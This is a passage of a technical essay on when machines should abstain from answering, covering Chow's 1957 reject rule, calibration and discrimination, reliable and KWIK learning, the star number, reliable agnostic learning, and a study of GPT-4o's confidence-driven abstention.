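# Is recognizing the boundary of one's knowledge easier than knowing the answer?

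## Confidence and the decision to abstain, from 1957

Abstention means declining to answer a question, such as by saying "I don't know". A train passenger asked for the birthday of the stranger in the next seat can tell at once that they don't know it, although finding it would take a conversation or a search through public records. Engineers have been building machines that can abstain since the 1950s, when the task was reading printed numerals on business documents. Abstention matters again with language models, the programs behind chatbots, which sometimes give a birthday they have no basis for. Recognizing that the answer is missing is easier than finding it for the passenger, but whether it is easier for machines depends a good deal on the kind of question and on what "easier" means.

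In the birthday question, knowing the date, knowing whether one knows it, and using that knowledge to decide whether to answer are separate things. A quiz contestant may know that a date is a guess and still say it because the rules don't penalize wrong answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, make the same distinction between forming a sense of confidence and acting on it, which they take from research on how humans and animals make decisions.

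Authors use the terms of this subject loosely. Here, capability means the share of questions a system gets right when it must answer all of them. Confidence is the system's estimate of the probability that its answer is right. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A system that answers half the questions and gets a tenth of its answers wrong has 50% coverage and 10% selective risk.

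The knowledge boundary of a system is the line between the questions it can answer correctly and those it cannot. The stranger's birthday is outside the passenger's boundary but inside the stranger's. An unanswerable question is one that nobody could answer as worded, such as the birthday of the stranger's sister when the stranger has no sister. Recognizing that this question is unanswerable takes knowledge of the stranger's family and has little to do with the limits of the answerer's knowledge.

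A hallucination is a plausible but false statement produced by a language model, such as an invented birthday. A base model is a language model after pretraining on a large body of text, and post-training is the later training that turns it into an assistant. As a model processes text, it computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, at each layer and word position. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these hidden states to predict some property, such as whether the answer the model is about to give will be right.

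"Easier" may mean less computation, if noticing that a name is unfamiliar takes fewer steps than retrieving a date. It may mean fewer examples, if a system can learn where its knowledge stops from less data than it would need to extend that knowledge. Or it may mean a simpler internal signal, one that a probe can read from a hidden state that does not contain the answer. A task can be easier in one of these senses but not in another. A signal that a probe reads in a single step may have taken an enormous amount of training to form, and a rule that takes almost no computation to run may need a great many examples to learn.

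### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out the first general rule for when a machine should abstain in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957; reprinted in Ashok Agrawala's 1977 anthology *Machine Recognition of Patterns*). The machine read numerals and symbols printed in magnetic ink. A read head turned each character into an electrical signal, and a circuit compared it with the ideal signal for every possible character and picked the best match. Because of worn printing and electrical noise, real signals never matched an ideal signal exactly. One crude safeguard was to reject a character whenever the two best matches had scores that were too close. Chow used statistical decision theory to find the best possible safeguard, which was to assign a penalty to every outcome and choose the decision with the lowest expected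 penalty. The penalties could differ between errors, since reading a four as an asterisk may do less damage than reading it as a nine.

If all errors cost the same, the derivation takes two lines. Let an error cost 1, a right answer 0 and an abstention c, and let p be the probability that the system's best answer is right. Answering costs 1 − p on average. Abstaining costs c for certain. So the system should answer when 1 − p is no larger than c, which is to say when

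p ≥ 1 − c.

With c at 0.25, the system answers when it is at least 75% confident and otherwise abstains. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), Chow gave the version for arbitrary costs, in which c becomes the cost of abstaining minus the cost of being right, divided by the cost of an error minus the cost of being right. An exam that gives one point for a right answer, takes away three for a wrong one and gives nothing for a blank works out at c = 1/4, so again a threshold of 75%. An exam that gives zero for wrong answers and blanks alike has c = 1 and a threshold of zero, and a sensible candidate fills in everything. (Scoring rules that state a confidence target outright come up again with the hallucination debate of 2025.)

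Later work has largely kept this model. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, still let a classifier either predict and risk a loss or abstain for a small fixed penalty. The penalty represents something different in each application. Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning with Abstentions*, mention a doctor who orders more laboratory tests before committing to a diagnosis, which takes time and money, and a voice assistant that asks the user to rephrase, which lengthens the conversation. They also separate the abstention function from the predictor, so that a threshold on the predictor's confidence is only one natural choice for that function. This matters for the question of ease because an abstention function could in principle be much simpler than the predictor, since it only has to determine whether p is above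 or below 1 − c, without computing p.

Once a system has p, abstaining well only requires comparing two numbers, so all the difficulty is in getting p. The optimum machine needed the statistics of the printing noise, and Chow conceded in 1957 that a realistic estimate of these was usually "not easy to obtain".

The estimate p needs to be accurate only near the threshold. If the threshold is 75%, a system that reports 85% when the truth is 97% is still right to answer, but one that reports 78% when the truth is 72% answers when it should abstain. Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues, in *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option*, therefore trained classifiers with a loss function that focuses on estimating probabilities near Chow's thresholds. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), in *Classification with a Reject Option Using a Hinge Loss*, proved that with more examples, the expected loss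 of a classifier that can abstain falls quickly toward the best achievable if the true probabilities are rarely close to certain critical values.

Choosing wrongly between answering and abstaining adds an average loss equal to the distance between the true p and 1 − c. Answering at 72% when the threshold is 75%, for example, loses only the equivalent of 0.03 errors on average. Mistakes near the threshold are common but do little harm. The harmful ones come from estimates that are badly off and cross the threshold by a wide margin, as when a system is 90% confident of a stranger's birthday. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer.

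Chow's 1970 paper contains a result that shows how much exact confidence would be worth. Suppose a machine becomes slightly more cautious, lowering the highest chance of error it will tolerate from t to a little less than t. The cases it newly rejects are precisely those with an error probability of about t, so the error rate falls by t times the increase in rejections. Adding up these small steps gives the whole error rate from the rejection rate alone:

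E(t) = −∫₀ᵗ s dR(s),

where R(s) is the share of cases the machine rejects at tolerance s. A machine with exact probabilities could therefore work out how often it is wrong by counting its own rejections, with no answer key. Real machines estimate their probabilities from samples. For that situation, with normally distributed measurements, Fukunaga and Kessell (1972), in *Application of Optimum Error-Reject Functions*, found that the calculation underestimates the true error rate, and that how it performs depends on the number of samples relative to the number of measurements. A system that gets its confidence from limited data will tend to think too well of itself, at least in this case.

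### One hundred birthdays

People often confuse two properties of confidence, which a small example can separate. If a system has to give the birthdays of 100 people and gets 40 right, its capability is 40%. Its confidence in those 100 answers can vary while the answers stay the same.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

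In the flat version, the system gives every date a confidence of 0.4. This is perfectly calibrated, since 40% of the dates are right, but it is useless for deciding which questions to answer. Right and wrong answers get the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5, and any threshold makes the system answer everything or nothing.

In the two-level version, the system assigns a confidence of 0.7 to its answers for fifty well-known people and 0.1 to its answers for fifty obscure ones. It gets 35 of the well-known birthdays right and 5 of the obscure ones, so this version is perfectly calibrated too. There are 40 × 60 = 2,400 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in 35 × 45 = 1,575 of these pairs, and the two tie in 750. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or about 0.81. If the system answers only for the well-known people,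 its coverage is 50% and its selective risk is 30%.

The perfect version has confidence 1 on the 40 right dates and 0 on the 60 wrong ones, so it answers those 40 questions and makes no errors.

Chow's rule puts a price on the difference. Let an abstention cost 0.4, so that the threshold is 0.6:

| Version | AUROC | Coverage | Wrong answers given | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (0.4 throughout) | 0.5 | 0% | 0 | 40 |
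| Two-level (0.7 and 0.1) | 0.81 | 50% | 15 | 35 |
| Perfect (1 and 0) | 1 | 40% | 0 | 24 |

Answering all 100 questions would result in a loss of 60. The flat version does better than that only by never answering, which a system with no knowledge could also do. A system with no insight into its own answers can avoid all errors by always abstaining, at zero coverage, or achieve perfect calibration through constant confidence, at zero discrimination. So neither a low error count nor good calibration is enough to show that a system can tell what it knows.

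No version, however good its confidence, could answer more than 40 of the questions without an error, because abstaining removes wrong answers but never turns one into a right answer. Capability therefore limits error-free coverage, and discrimination determines how near a system comes to that limit. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) give the best possible accuracy at every level of coverage. If a classifier that must always answer has accuracy a, the best accuracy it can reach at coverage k is 1 when k is no larger than a, and a/k above that. They call the shortfall from this ideal the selective classification gap. At 50% coverage, the ideal for the hundred birthdays is 40 right out of 50, or 80%, and the two-level version gets 70%, a gap of ten points. At 40% coverage, the ideal is 100%, but the two-level version still gets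 about 70% because it cannot rank one well-known person above another.

Recalibration closes very little of this gap. Suppose a system put 0.2 on its 40 right dates and 0.1 on its 60 wrong ones. It would discriminate perfectly but be terribly calibrated, and Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.6 would have it abstain from everything. Someone who checked a handful of its answers could fix this by relabeling 0.2 as 1 and 0.1 as 0. Relabeling can't fix the flat version, which has only one label. Rabanser and Papernot point out that any correction that preserves the order of the scores leaves the same questions answered at each coverage, so the gap doesn't change. In their tests on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 categories, a popular correction called temperature scaling improved calibration across three kinds of network but left the gap largely unchanged, though it can have a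 small effect because it can reorder cases slightly. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most, because averaging changes how the images rank. Averaging also tends to improve the answers, so that comparison doesn't cleanly separate discrimination from capability.

The cap can also be out of reach for a machine that has the exact probabilities. Chow gives a case with two equally common patterns, one producing measurements spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other between 0.5 and 2.5. A reading between 0.5 and 1 could come from either. Three eighths of all readings fall there, and the best guess about them is right two times in three. A machine that always answers is therefore wrong one time in eight, which puts the cap on error-free coverage at 87.5%. To make no errors, it has to reject every reading in the overlap, which lowers its coverage to 62.5% and loses two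 right answers for every error avoided. Chow's 1957 paper describes the same policy for printed characters, with an "error-free" machine that rejects any signal more than one character could have produced. Learners from later decades that tolerate no error follow a similar policy.

A model can also be good at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones and still make poor decisions about when to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 1,000 factual questions with four options each. When it had to choose an option, it got 63.7% right. They measured its confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the options, and on a separate set of similar questions this confidence had an AUROC of 0.90. Then they added a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and answered 13.4% wrongly. So it was right on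 69.1% of the questions it chose to answer, only about five points more than when it had to answer every question.

GPT-4o's coverage of 43.4% was well under the cap of 63.7%, so with perfect discrimination it need not have made any errors. Even an AUROC of 0.90 should have raised accuracy by far more than five points. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, answering the most confident 43.4% of the questions would give an accuracy of roughly 94%. GPT-4o's decisions did partly follow its confidence. In the curve that Kumaran and colleagues fitted, the odds of abstaining are even at a confidence of about 77% and change gradually on either side, whereas Chow's rule would switch abruptly from abstaining to answering. Some of the loss may come from the wording of the task, because the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option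 (all of them had one), and in 18% of cases the model's top choice among the four real options changed once abstaining was allowed. Even so, GPT-4o's decisions left much of the information in its confidence scores unused.

### How many answers are possible

Suppose a system is asked whether the stranger's birthday falls in the first half of the year. It answers yes, and a detector, meaning anything that judges whether the system's answer is right, finds that this answer is probably wrong. Then "no" is probably right, and anyone who has both outputs has a better answer than the system's.

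A detector that judges whether a system's answers to yes/no questions are right can also be used to answer those questions. Keeping the answers it judges right and reversing the ones it judges wrong gives a correct answer exactly when the detector's verdict is correct. A detector that is correct 90% of the time therefore lets us answer 90% of the questions correctly. Conversely, a system that answers 90% of yes/no questions correctly can check another system's answers by comparing them with its own. Each conversion adds only a reversal or a comparison, so judging answers to such questions correctly cannot be much easier than giving them.

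The argument applies only to answers that are less than 50% likely to be right, so it covers fewer cases than it may seem to. Often the reason to abstain is that an answer is 60% likely to be right when the stakes require 95%. Reversing that answer would make it 40% likely to be right. A detector that separates nearly certain yes/no answers from merely likely ones is therefore useful, even though it provides no new answers. But a detector that picks out yes/no answers that are probably wrong would also make the system better at answering, because the system could reverse them.

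Under Chow's rule, too, the value of abstaining depends on the number of possible answers. With n possible answers, the likeliest one has a probability of at least 1/n. If the penalty for an error is 1, abstaining is therefore never the better choice once its own penalty exceeds 1 − 1/n. That limit is 1/2 for two answers and 364/365 for a birthday, ignoring leap years. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.9, a system should always guess which half of the year the stranger was born in, but it should withhold an exact date if its confidence is below 10%. The number of options also affects how much of a system's capability is luck. Blind guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right and one birthday in 365. No system can identify its lucky guesses in advance, so the cap on error-free coverage is somewhat too high on multiple-choice tests.

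Reversal barely helps with exact dates, because learning that March 14 is wrong leaves 364 other days. Picking out one day of the year takes about 8.5 bits of information, and ruling out one day supplies about 0.004 of a bit. A detector that marked every guess about a stranger's birthday as wrong would be correct 364 times in 365 without storing any birthdays, but this is equivalent to always abstaining, and its AUROC is 0.5.

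If a detector could judge any date, detecting errors would again be about as hard as answering, because someone could try all 365 days and keep the one it accepted. To abstain, a system only needs a detector that can judge the date it produced. The detector may manage that from evidence unrelated to dates, such as how rarely the person's name appeared in training. Among the hundred birthdays, a perfect detector of this kind would flag all 60 wrong dates. Replacing each flagged date with another day at random would correct, on average, about one sixth of one date, whereas reversing 60 wrong answers to yes/no questions would correct all of them.

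## Learners that may never be wrong, 1988 to 2016

Chow's rule lets a system answer when it is confident enough. In the late 1980s, learning theorists began to study a stricter requirement, under which a program may answer only when it cannot be wrong. The work that followed gave the first formal evidence that knowing one's limits can be harder than predicting well.

Rivest and Sloan (1988) defined the requirement precisely in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*. A learner sees examples that a hidden rule has labeled "yes" or "no", then produces a program that can output "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The learner is reliable if every "yes" and "no" the program gives is correct. A program that always output "I don't know" would meet this condition, so the program must also be useful. For any small ε and δ fixed in advance, the program must, with probability at least 1 − δ,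 output "I don't know" on no more than a fraction ε of new cases. The learner must do this in reasonable (polynomial) time, whatever the distribution of cases.

Leslie Valiant introduced the ordinary standard, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, in 1984. It has the same form, except that the learner may give wrong answers on the fraction ε instead of abstaining. A reliable and useful learner becomes a PAC learner if it guesses wherever it would have abstained, so meeting the stricter standard can't be easier than meeting the ordinary one.

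Rivest and Sloan use the example of learning who counts as a dependent for tax purposes. A teacher breaks the definition into small pieces, such as "is my child or my parent", and teaches one piece at a time. For each piece, the learner keeps a list of all the simple formulas that fit the examples so far. When every formula on the list classifies a person the same way, that classification must be right, because the correct formula is on the list. When the formulas differ, the learner abstains. This might happen with an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose parents, grandparents and so on have all died, because the examples may never have covered such a rare case. Since each piece has its own list, the learner can tell which piece is in doubt and ask the teacher for more examples of it.

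### Unanimous rules

The same strategy works for any collection of candidate rules, provided that the true rule is among them and the labels contain no mistakes. The learner discards every rule that conflicts with an example and answers a new case only if all the remaining rules agree on it. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) proved in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that no learner with a guarantee of zero errors can answer more often. If a learner answers a case on which the remaining rules disagree, at least one of those rules contradicts its answer. That rule fits every example the learner has seen, so it could be the true one, in which case the answer is wrong.

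How often such a learner abstains depends on the set of possible rules. Suppose the rule is a hidden cut-off between 0 and 1, and every number at or above it is labeled yes. After n random examples, the cut-off could be anywhere between the highest number labeled no and the lowest labeled yes. The remaining rules disagree only inside this gap, so the learner abstains only there. On average, the nearest example on each side of the cut-off is about 1/n away, so the gap is about 2/n wide. After 100 examples, the learner abstains on about 2% of new cases.

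An ordinary learner would put its cut-off in the middle of the gap and answer everything. Its average error rate is about 1/(2n) after n examples, or half a percent after 100. A learner that is never wrong abstains roughly four times for every error it prevents, which is worthwhile if an abstention is less than a quarter as bad as an error. As examples accumulate, the abstention rate and the ordinary learner's error rate fall at the same speed.

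Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, show that a learner may have to abstain many times to avoid ever making a mistake. Their example is a rule that is true of exactly one string of n bits. The learner sees strings one at a time, says whether the rule is true of each or abstains, and is then told the right answer. A learner that always guesses "no" errs only once, when the special string appears, and then knows the rule. A learner that may never err has to abstain on every new string until it has either seen the special one or eliminated all the others. In the worst case it abstains 2ⁿ − 1 times, which is 1,048,575 times for strings of 20 bits.

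The two learners have the same information throughout, so the example distinguishes being right from being certain of being right. After half a million strings, the guesser may have been right every time without ever having been able to prove its answer.

### Questions in the worst order

The one-string example belongs to the KWIK model, which Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) introduced in *Knows What It Knows*. An imaginary opponent picks the true rule from a known collection, then chooses questions one at a time to make the learner's task as hard as possible. For each question, the learner must either give an answer accurate to within a set tolerance or abstain and observe the true output. A single inaccurate answer fails the whole run, and the probability of failure must stay below a limit δ. A good KWIK learner also has a limit on its total number of abstentions, ideally one that grows only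 polynomially with the size of the problem.

Li and colleagues came to this from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and its choices determine what it observes. They describe a traveler who repeatedly chooses among three routes without knowing what the road segments cost. Each segment has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The traveler first takes the middle route, which costs 13. A traveler who then fits plausible weights to the data estimates that the other two routes cost 14 each and takes the middle one forever, although the top route costs 12. A KWIK learner instead works out which costs follow from the data. One segment of the top route has features that no combination of the observed segments can reproduce, so the data don't determine its cost, and the traveler has a reason to try it.

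In this problem, recognizing the boundary of knowledge is easy. The learner can work out a segment's cost if its features are a linear combination of those already observed. Checking this takes only the features, so the boundary depends on which segments the learner has observed and not on their costs. With d features and no noise, the learner abstains at most d times, because each abstention adds a feature vector that is linearly independent of those already observed.

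Structure can help with yes/no rules as well. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, a learner must predict whether a fight will break out at a bar with n regular patrons, one who starts fights and another who prevents them when present. A learner that memorizes the outcome for every combination of patrons may abstain 2ⁿ times. One that keeps a list of the possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker abstains at most n(n − 1) times, since each abstention eliminates at least one pair. For 20 patrons, this reduces the maximum number of abstentions from over a million to 380.

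In mistake-bound learning, an older model than KWIK that comes from Nick Littlestone's work in the 1980s, the learner must answer every question and is judged by its total number of mistakes. Any KWIK learner becomes a mistake-bound learner if it guesses instead of abstaining, and it then makes at most as many mistakes as it would have made abstentions. The conversion doesn't work in reverse. For rules of the form "yes only if these particular features are all present", Li and colleagues note that a learner can guess "no" whenever it is unsure and make at most n + 1 mistakes with n features, whereas the number of times a KWIK learner abstains may have to grow like 2^(n/2).

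Even a cut-off on a line is hard to learn without error when an opponent chooses the questions. Suppose there are 2²⁰ possible cut-offs. A learner that follows the majority of the remaining cut-offs makes at most 20 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. If the learner may never be wrong, the opponent can keep asking about a point that separates one cut-off from all the rest, then reveal the answer that eliminates only that one. The learner abstains 1,048,575 times, as in the one-string example. The learner's 2/n rate depended on random examples, which usually fall far enough apart to eliminate many cut-offs at once.

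### When abstentions become rare

El-Yaniv and Wiener returned to random examples. Their learner trains on m of them, receives no more labels afterwards, and must have zero risk with certainty. They call this perfect learning, and the question is how much coverage it leaves. For a collection of N rules, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the unanimity strategy abstains on at most a fraction

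(1/m) · (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

of new cases. (If there are fewer possible inputs than rules, the number of inputs replaces N.) The corresponding bound on the error rate of an ordinary learner has ln N in place of N ln 2. With 1,000 rules and δ at 5%, about 1,000 examples are enough to guarantee an error rate below 1%. Guaranteeing an abstention rate below 1% takes about 70,000. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that the dependence on N is unavoidable in general, and the rules they used for the proof are again ones that are true of a single item.

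With infinitely many rules, coverage may be zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener place points on two arcs that bulge toward each other, with yes on one arc and no on the other, and let the rules be all the straight lines that could separate them. An ordinary learner does well here, since any line that separates a decent number of examples will classify nearly all new points correctly. But because the arcs are curved, every unseen point sticks out a little beyond its labeled neighbors, and some line cuts it off from them while still classifying all the examples correctly. Other lines that fit the examples keep the point on its neighbors' side, so the learner must abstain on every unseen point, however many examples it has. With less contrived data, such as points from a mixture of bell-shaped clouds, the unanimity strategy does have guaranteed coverage, which approaches 100% as examples accumulate.

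When a learner requires certainty, its abstention function tends to be more complicated than its predictor, although Cortes and colleagues' separation of the two allows it to be much simpler. A linear predictor is one straight boundary, however many examples went into it. The region where all the remaining linear predictors agree is a many-sided shape, and El-Yaniv and Wiener's bound on its number of sides grows with the number of examples that define it.

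The star number is a better guide than the number of rules to how often a reliable learner abstains on random examples, since a thousand possible cut-offs on a line lead to far fewer abstentions than a thousand candidate strings. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) introduced it in a study of learners that choose which examples to have labeled. A set of points is a star around a rule if, for each point in the set, the collection of rules contains another rule that differs from the first at that point and at no other point in the set. The star number s is the size of the largest star in the collection, or infinity if there are stars of every size.

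For cut-offs on a line, s is 2. Moving the cut-off slightly can change the label of the nearest point on its left or right, but it can't change a third point's label without also changing one of these. For the one-string rule, s is 2ⁿ − 1, because any string can be exchanged for any other without affecting the rest. Yet both collections have a VC dimension of 1, where the VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. This is the standard measure of how many examples ordinary learning takes, and by it the two collections look about equally easy.

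A short argument connects the star number to abstention. Draw m + 1 random examples and set each of them aside in turn. A reliable learner trained on the other m abstains on the one set aside only if some rule fits the m and gets this one wrong. The examples for which that happens form a star around the true rule, so there are at most s of them. Any of the m + 1 is equally likely to be the new case, so the average probability of abstaining is at most

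s / (m + 1).

For cut-offs this gives 2/(m + 1), matching the width of the gap. If s is infinite, no such guarantee is possible. For any number of examples, there is a star so large that the examples include only a small fraction of its points, and if new cases are drawn evenly from those points, almost all of them remain in dispute. So abstentions are guaranteed to become rare under every distribution exactly when the star number is finite. Straight lines in the plane have an infinite star number, because a line can separate any single point on a circle from the others. This is also why abstentions do not become rare for lines in the example of the two arcs.

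Hanneke and Yang found that nearly all the measures of difficulty previously proposed for learners that request labels equal the star number in the worst case, including the measure from which El-Yaniv and Wiener derived their coverage guarantees. Abstaining and requesting labels are related because, as Balsubramani (2015) points out in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, abstaining in the KWIK model amounts to requesting a label. When the remaining rules disagree on a case, a reliable learner can't answer it, and learning its label would rule out some of those rules.

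### The cost in computation

The gaps between mistakes and abstentions concern how much a learner must observe before it can be certain. They hold even for learners with unlimited computing power, so they don't depend on any unproved assumption. Results about computing time are weaker, and most assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Cryptographers generally believe they do, but nobody has proved it.

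If they do exist, no efficient program can PAC-learn arbitrary Boolean formulas of moderate size, which is why Rivest and Sloan needed a teacher. But this difficulty affects ordinary learners as much as reliable ones, so it doesn't separate them. Under the same assumption, Avrim Blum showed in 1994 that some collections of rules can be learned efficiently from random examples, but no efficient learner can keep its mistakes few when an opponent orders the questions. An efficient KWIK learner would also make few mistakes if it guessed instead of saying "I don't know", so those collections have no efficient KWIK learner either. This separates efficient KWIK learning from efficient PAC learning, but the opponent's control over the questions is enough to cause the difficulty, even without a demand for certainty.

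When the questions are random, checking for certainty may add rather little computation. Keeping a list of all the remaining rules is hopeless if there are exponentially many, but El-Yaniv and Wiener found a way around this for linear rules. To decide whether to answer a new case, their program adds it to the examples with the label yes and tests whether some linear rule fits them all, and then does the same with the label no. If both tests succeed, the program abstains. Each test is a standard problem with efficient solutions. The same trick works for any collection in which a program can quickly find a rule that fits the examples or establish that there is none. Deciding whether the answer is settled then takes two fits, where an ordinary learner would fit one rule and reuse it for every later question. (Noisy labels spoil this, because the corresponding strategy has to find the rule with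 the fewest errors, and Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, acknowledge that this is a computational barrier.)

### Allowing a few mistakes

One can object that the hardness in all these results comes from demanding certainty. In the one-string example with 20 bits, if every string is equally likely to be the special one, the answer "no" to the first question is right with a probability of more than 99.9999%. Under Chow's rule, a learner would give that answer unless abstaining were penalized less than a millionth as much as an error. The KWIK learner's threshold is exactly 100%, so it would have to abstain a million times even if it had an excellent estimate of its own reliability.

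Sayedi and colleagues calculated how much allowing a few mistakes reduces abstentions. In the one-string example, allowing a single mistake reduces them from 2ⁿ − 1 to zero. For an arbitrary collection of a million rules and one permitted mistake, their learner counts how many of the remaining rules give yes and how many give no for each question. If the minority has fewer than 1,000 rules, the learner answers with the majority. Otherwise it abstains, and the true answer then eliminates at least 1,000 rules, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. If a majority answer is wrong, only the minority rules remain. There are fewer than 1,000 of them, and the learner can go back to answering only when they all agree. The total is at most about 2,000 abstentions, down from 999,999.

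With N rules and k permitted mistakes, the ceiling is (k + 1) · N^(1/(k+1)). For a million rules it falls quickly:

| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 |

A learner that always follows the majority makes at most twenty mistakes, since each one at least halves the number of remaining rules. Sayedi and colleagues liken the trade-off between making mistakes and saying "I don't know" to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with one egg has to try every floor from the bottom up, but a second egg allows much larger steps.

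The general method is slow when there are very many rules, because it has to count them. Sayedi and colleagues also give fast versions for some collections of rules, one of which can be illustrated with a food allergy. Suppose that a meal causes a reaction if it contains any of several unknown allergens, out of n possible ingredients. The learner predicts a reaction if the meal contains a known allergen, and no reaction if every ingredient is known to be safe. Otherwise, if two or more of the meal's ingredients are unclassified, it predicts a reaction, and if it is wrong, all of them must be safe. If exactly one is unclassified, it abstains, and the outcome shows whether that ingredient is an allergen. Since a mistake classifies at least two ingredients and an abstention classifies one, a learner that makes M mistakes abstains at most n − 2M times. By comparison, a learner that had to answer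 every question could make n mistakes, and one that could never be wrong might have to abstain exponentially often.

These ceilings hold for every collection of a given size, but many collections are easier. Li and colleagues had asked in 2008 whether some measure of a collection's complexity could predict how many abstentions KWIK learning takes. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016) gave such a measure for yes/no rules in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*. It applies to any number of allowed mistakes, and KWIK is the case where that number is zero. They represent the opponent's plan as a tree of questions, in which the next question depends on whether the learner said yes, said no or abstained. The extended Littlestone dimension is the largest total of mistakes and abstentions that such a plan can force on a learner allowed a given number of mistakes,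 and Zhang and Chaudhuri describe a learner that never exceeds it. With four possible cut-offs on a line, for instance, the opponent can force three abstentions if the learner may never err, but only two mistakes and abstentions in total if it may err once.

All of these counts assume that the true rule is in the collection. Zhang and Chaudhuri also considered the case where the true rule differs from some rule in the collection on at most l inputs. They found a finite collection for which any learner must make at least l mistakes unless it abstains infinitely many times.

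Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, allow that. Each rule in their collection may abstain, and they compare the learner with the rule that abstains least among those that make no mistakes. The learner finds out the right answer only when it abstains, so it occasionally abstains at random to catch rules that are making mistakes. Over T questions, it can hold its mistakes to about T^μ and its extra abstentions to about T^(1−μ), for any μ between 0 and 1, and no learner can improve on both rates at once. Ignoring factors that depend on the number of rules, a million questions might mean 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 extra abstentions, while reducing the mistakes to 100 would raise the extra abstentions to about 10,000.

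## Noise, subgroups and unfamiliar inputs, 2009 to 2026

Most of the learners that are not allowed to be wrong were given clean labels, and some rule in their collection fit every example. Real labels contain mistakes, and a simple rule rarely fits all of them. In agnostic learning, the labels can be anything, and the learner only has to find a program whose error rate is within ε of the lowest that any rule in the collection achieves. For many collections this takes far more computation than learning from clean labels, and learning to abstain can be easier than agnostic learning.

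### Noisy labels

Adam Kalai, Varun Kanade and Yishay Mansour added abstention to this setting in 2009, with a journal version in 2012, and called the result reliable agnostic learning. Their learner is measured against pairs of rules in which one rule has no false positives and the other has no false negatives. Such a pair answers only when its two rules agree, so every answer it gives is correct. The learner may answer wrongly on at most a fraction ε of cases, and it may abstain on at most ε more of them than the best such pair.

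Suppose the cases are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Below 0.3 the label is always no, above 0.6 it is always yes, and in between it is a coin flip. Any single cut-off in the middle region gets half of that region wrong, so the best error rate is 15%, and an agnostic learner has to come close to that rate. The best pair has one cut-off at 0.6, which produces no false yes answers, and one at 0.3, which produces no false no answers. The pair abstains on the 30% of cases between them and makes no errors.

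The definition is easy to meet when noise is spread across all inputs. If a random 1% of labels are wrong, the only way to avoid all false positives is to always answer no, and the only way to avoid all false negatives is to always answer yes. These two rules never agree, so a learner that always abstained would meet the definition.

A learner can look for the two rules separately, and sometimes one of them is very easy to find. Kanade and Thaler (2014), in *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning*, describe a method that suits a spam filter, where blocking an important message is much worse than letting some spam through. The filter flags a message if it contains any word on a list. To build the list, the method starts with every word in the vocabulary and removes those that appear in legitimate examples, ignoring the spam examples. For a vocabulary of n words, it needs on the order of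 n/ε² examples. The agnostic method they cite for rules of this type takes about 2^√n steps, ignoring smaller factors. With 10,000 words, that is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

The other half of the pair is a list that lets almost no spam through and, subject to that, blocks as little legitimate mail as possible. Finding it appears to be hard. If we swap yes and no, the task is to find a conjunction that almost never gives a wrong yes. A conjunction is a rule that gives yes only if several conditions all hold. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, point out that a fast method for this would also learn rules with several alternatives, such as "A and B, or C and D". Valiant asked in 1984 how to learn such rules efficiently, and the problem was still open when they wrote. If the true rule has s alternatives, none of them gives a wrong yes, and at least one covers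 at least 1/s of the cases where yes is right. The method would therefore find a rule somewhat better than guessing, and boosting, a standard technique, can combine many such rules into an accurate one.

For some collections, both halves of the pair are easier to find than the best single rule. A majority rule outputs yes if most of a hidden subset of n features are present. Kanade and Thaler showed how to learn majorities fully reliably in time of about 2^√n, while every agnostic method known at the time took time exponential in n. Both approaches fit a polynomial to the labels, with +1 for yes and −1 for no, and the running time grows steeply with the polynomial's degree. An agnostic learner needs a polynomial that stays close to +1 on every yes and close to −1 on every no. To avoid false yeses, a polynomial only has to stay close to −1 on every no. It can be arbitrarily large on the yeses,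 so a degree of about √n is enough.

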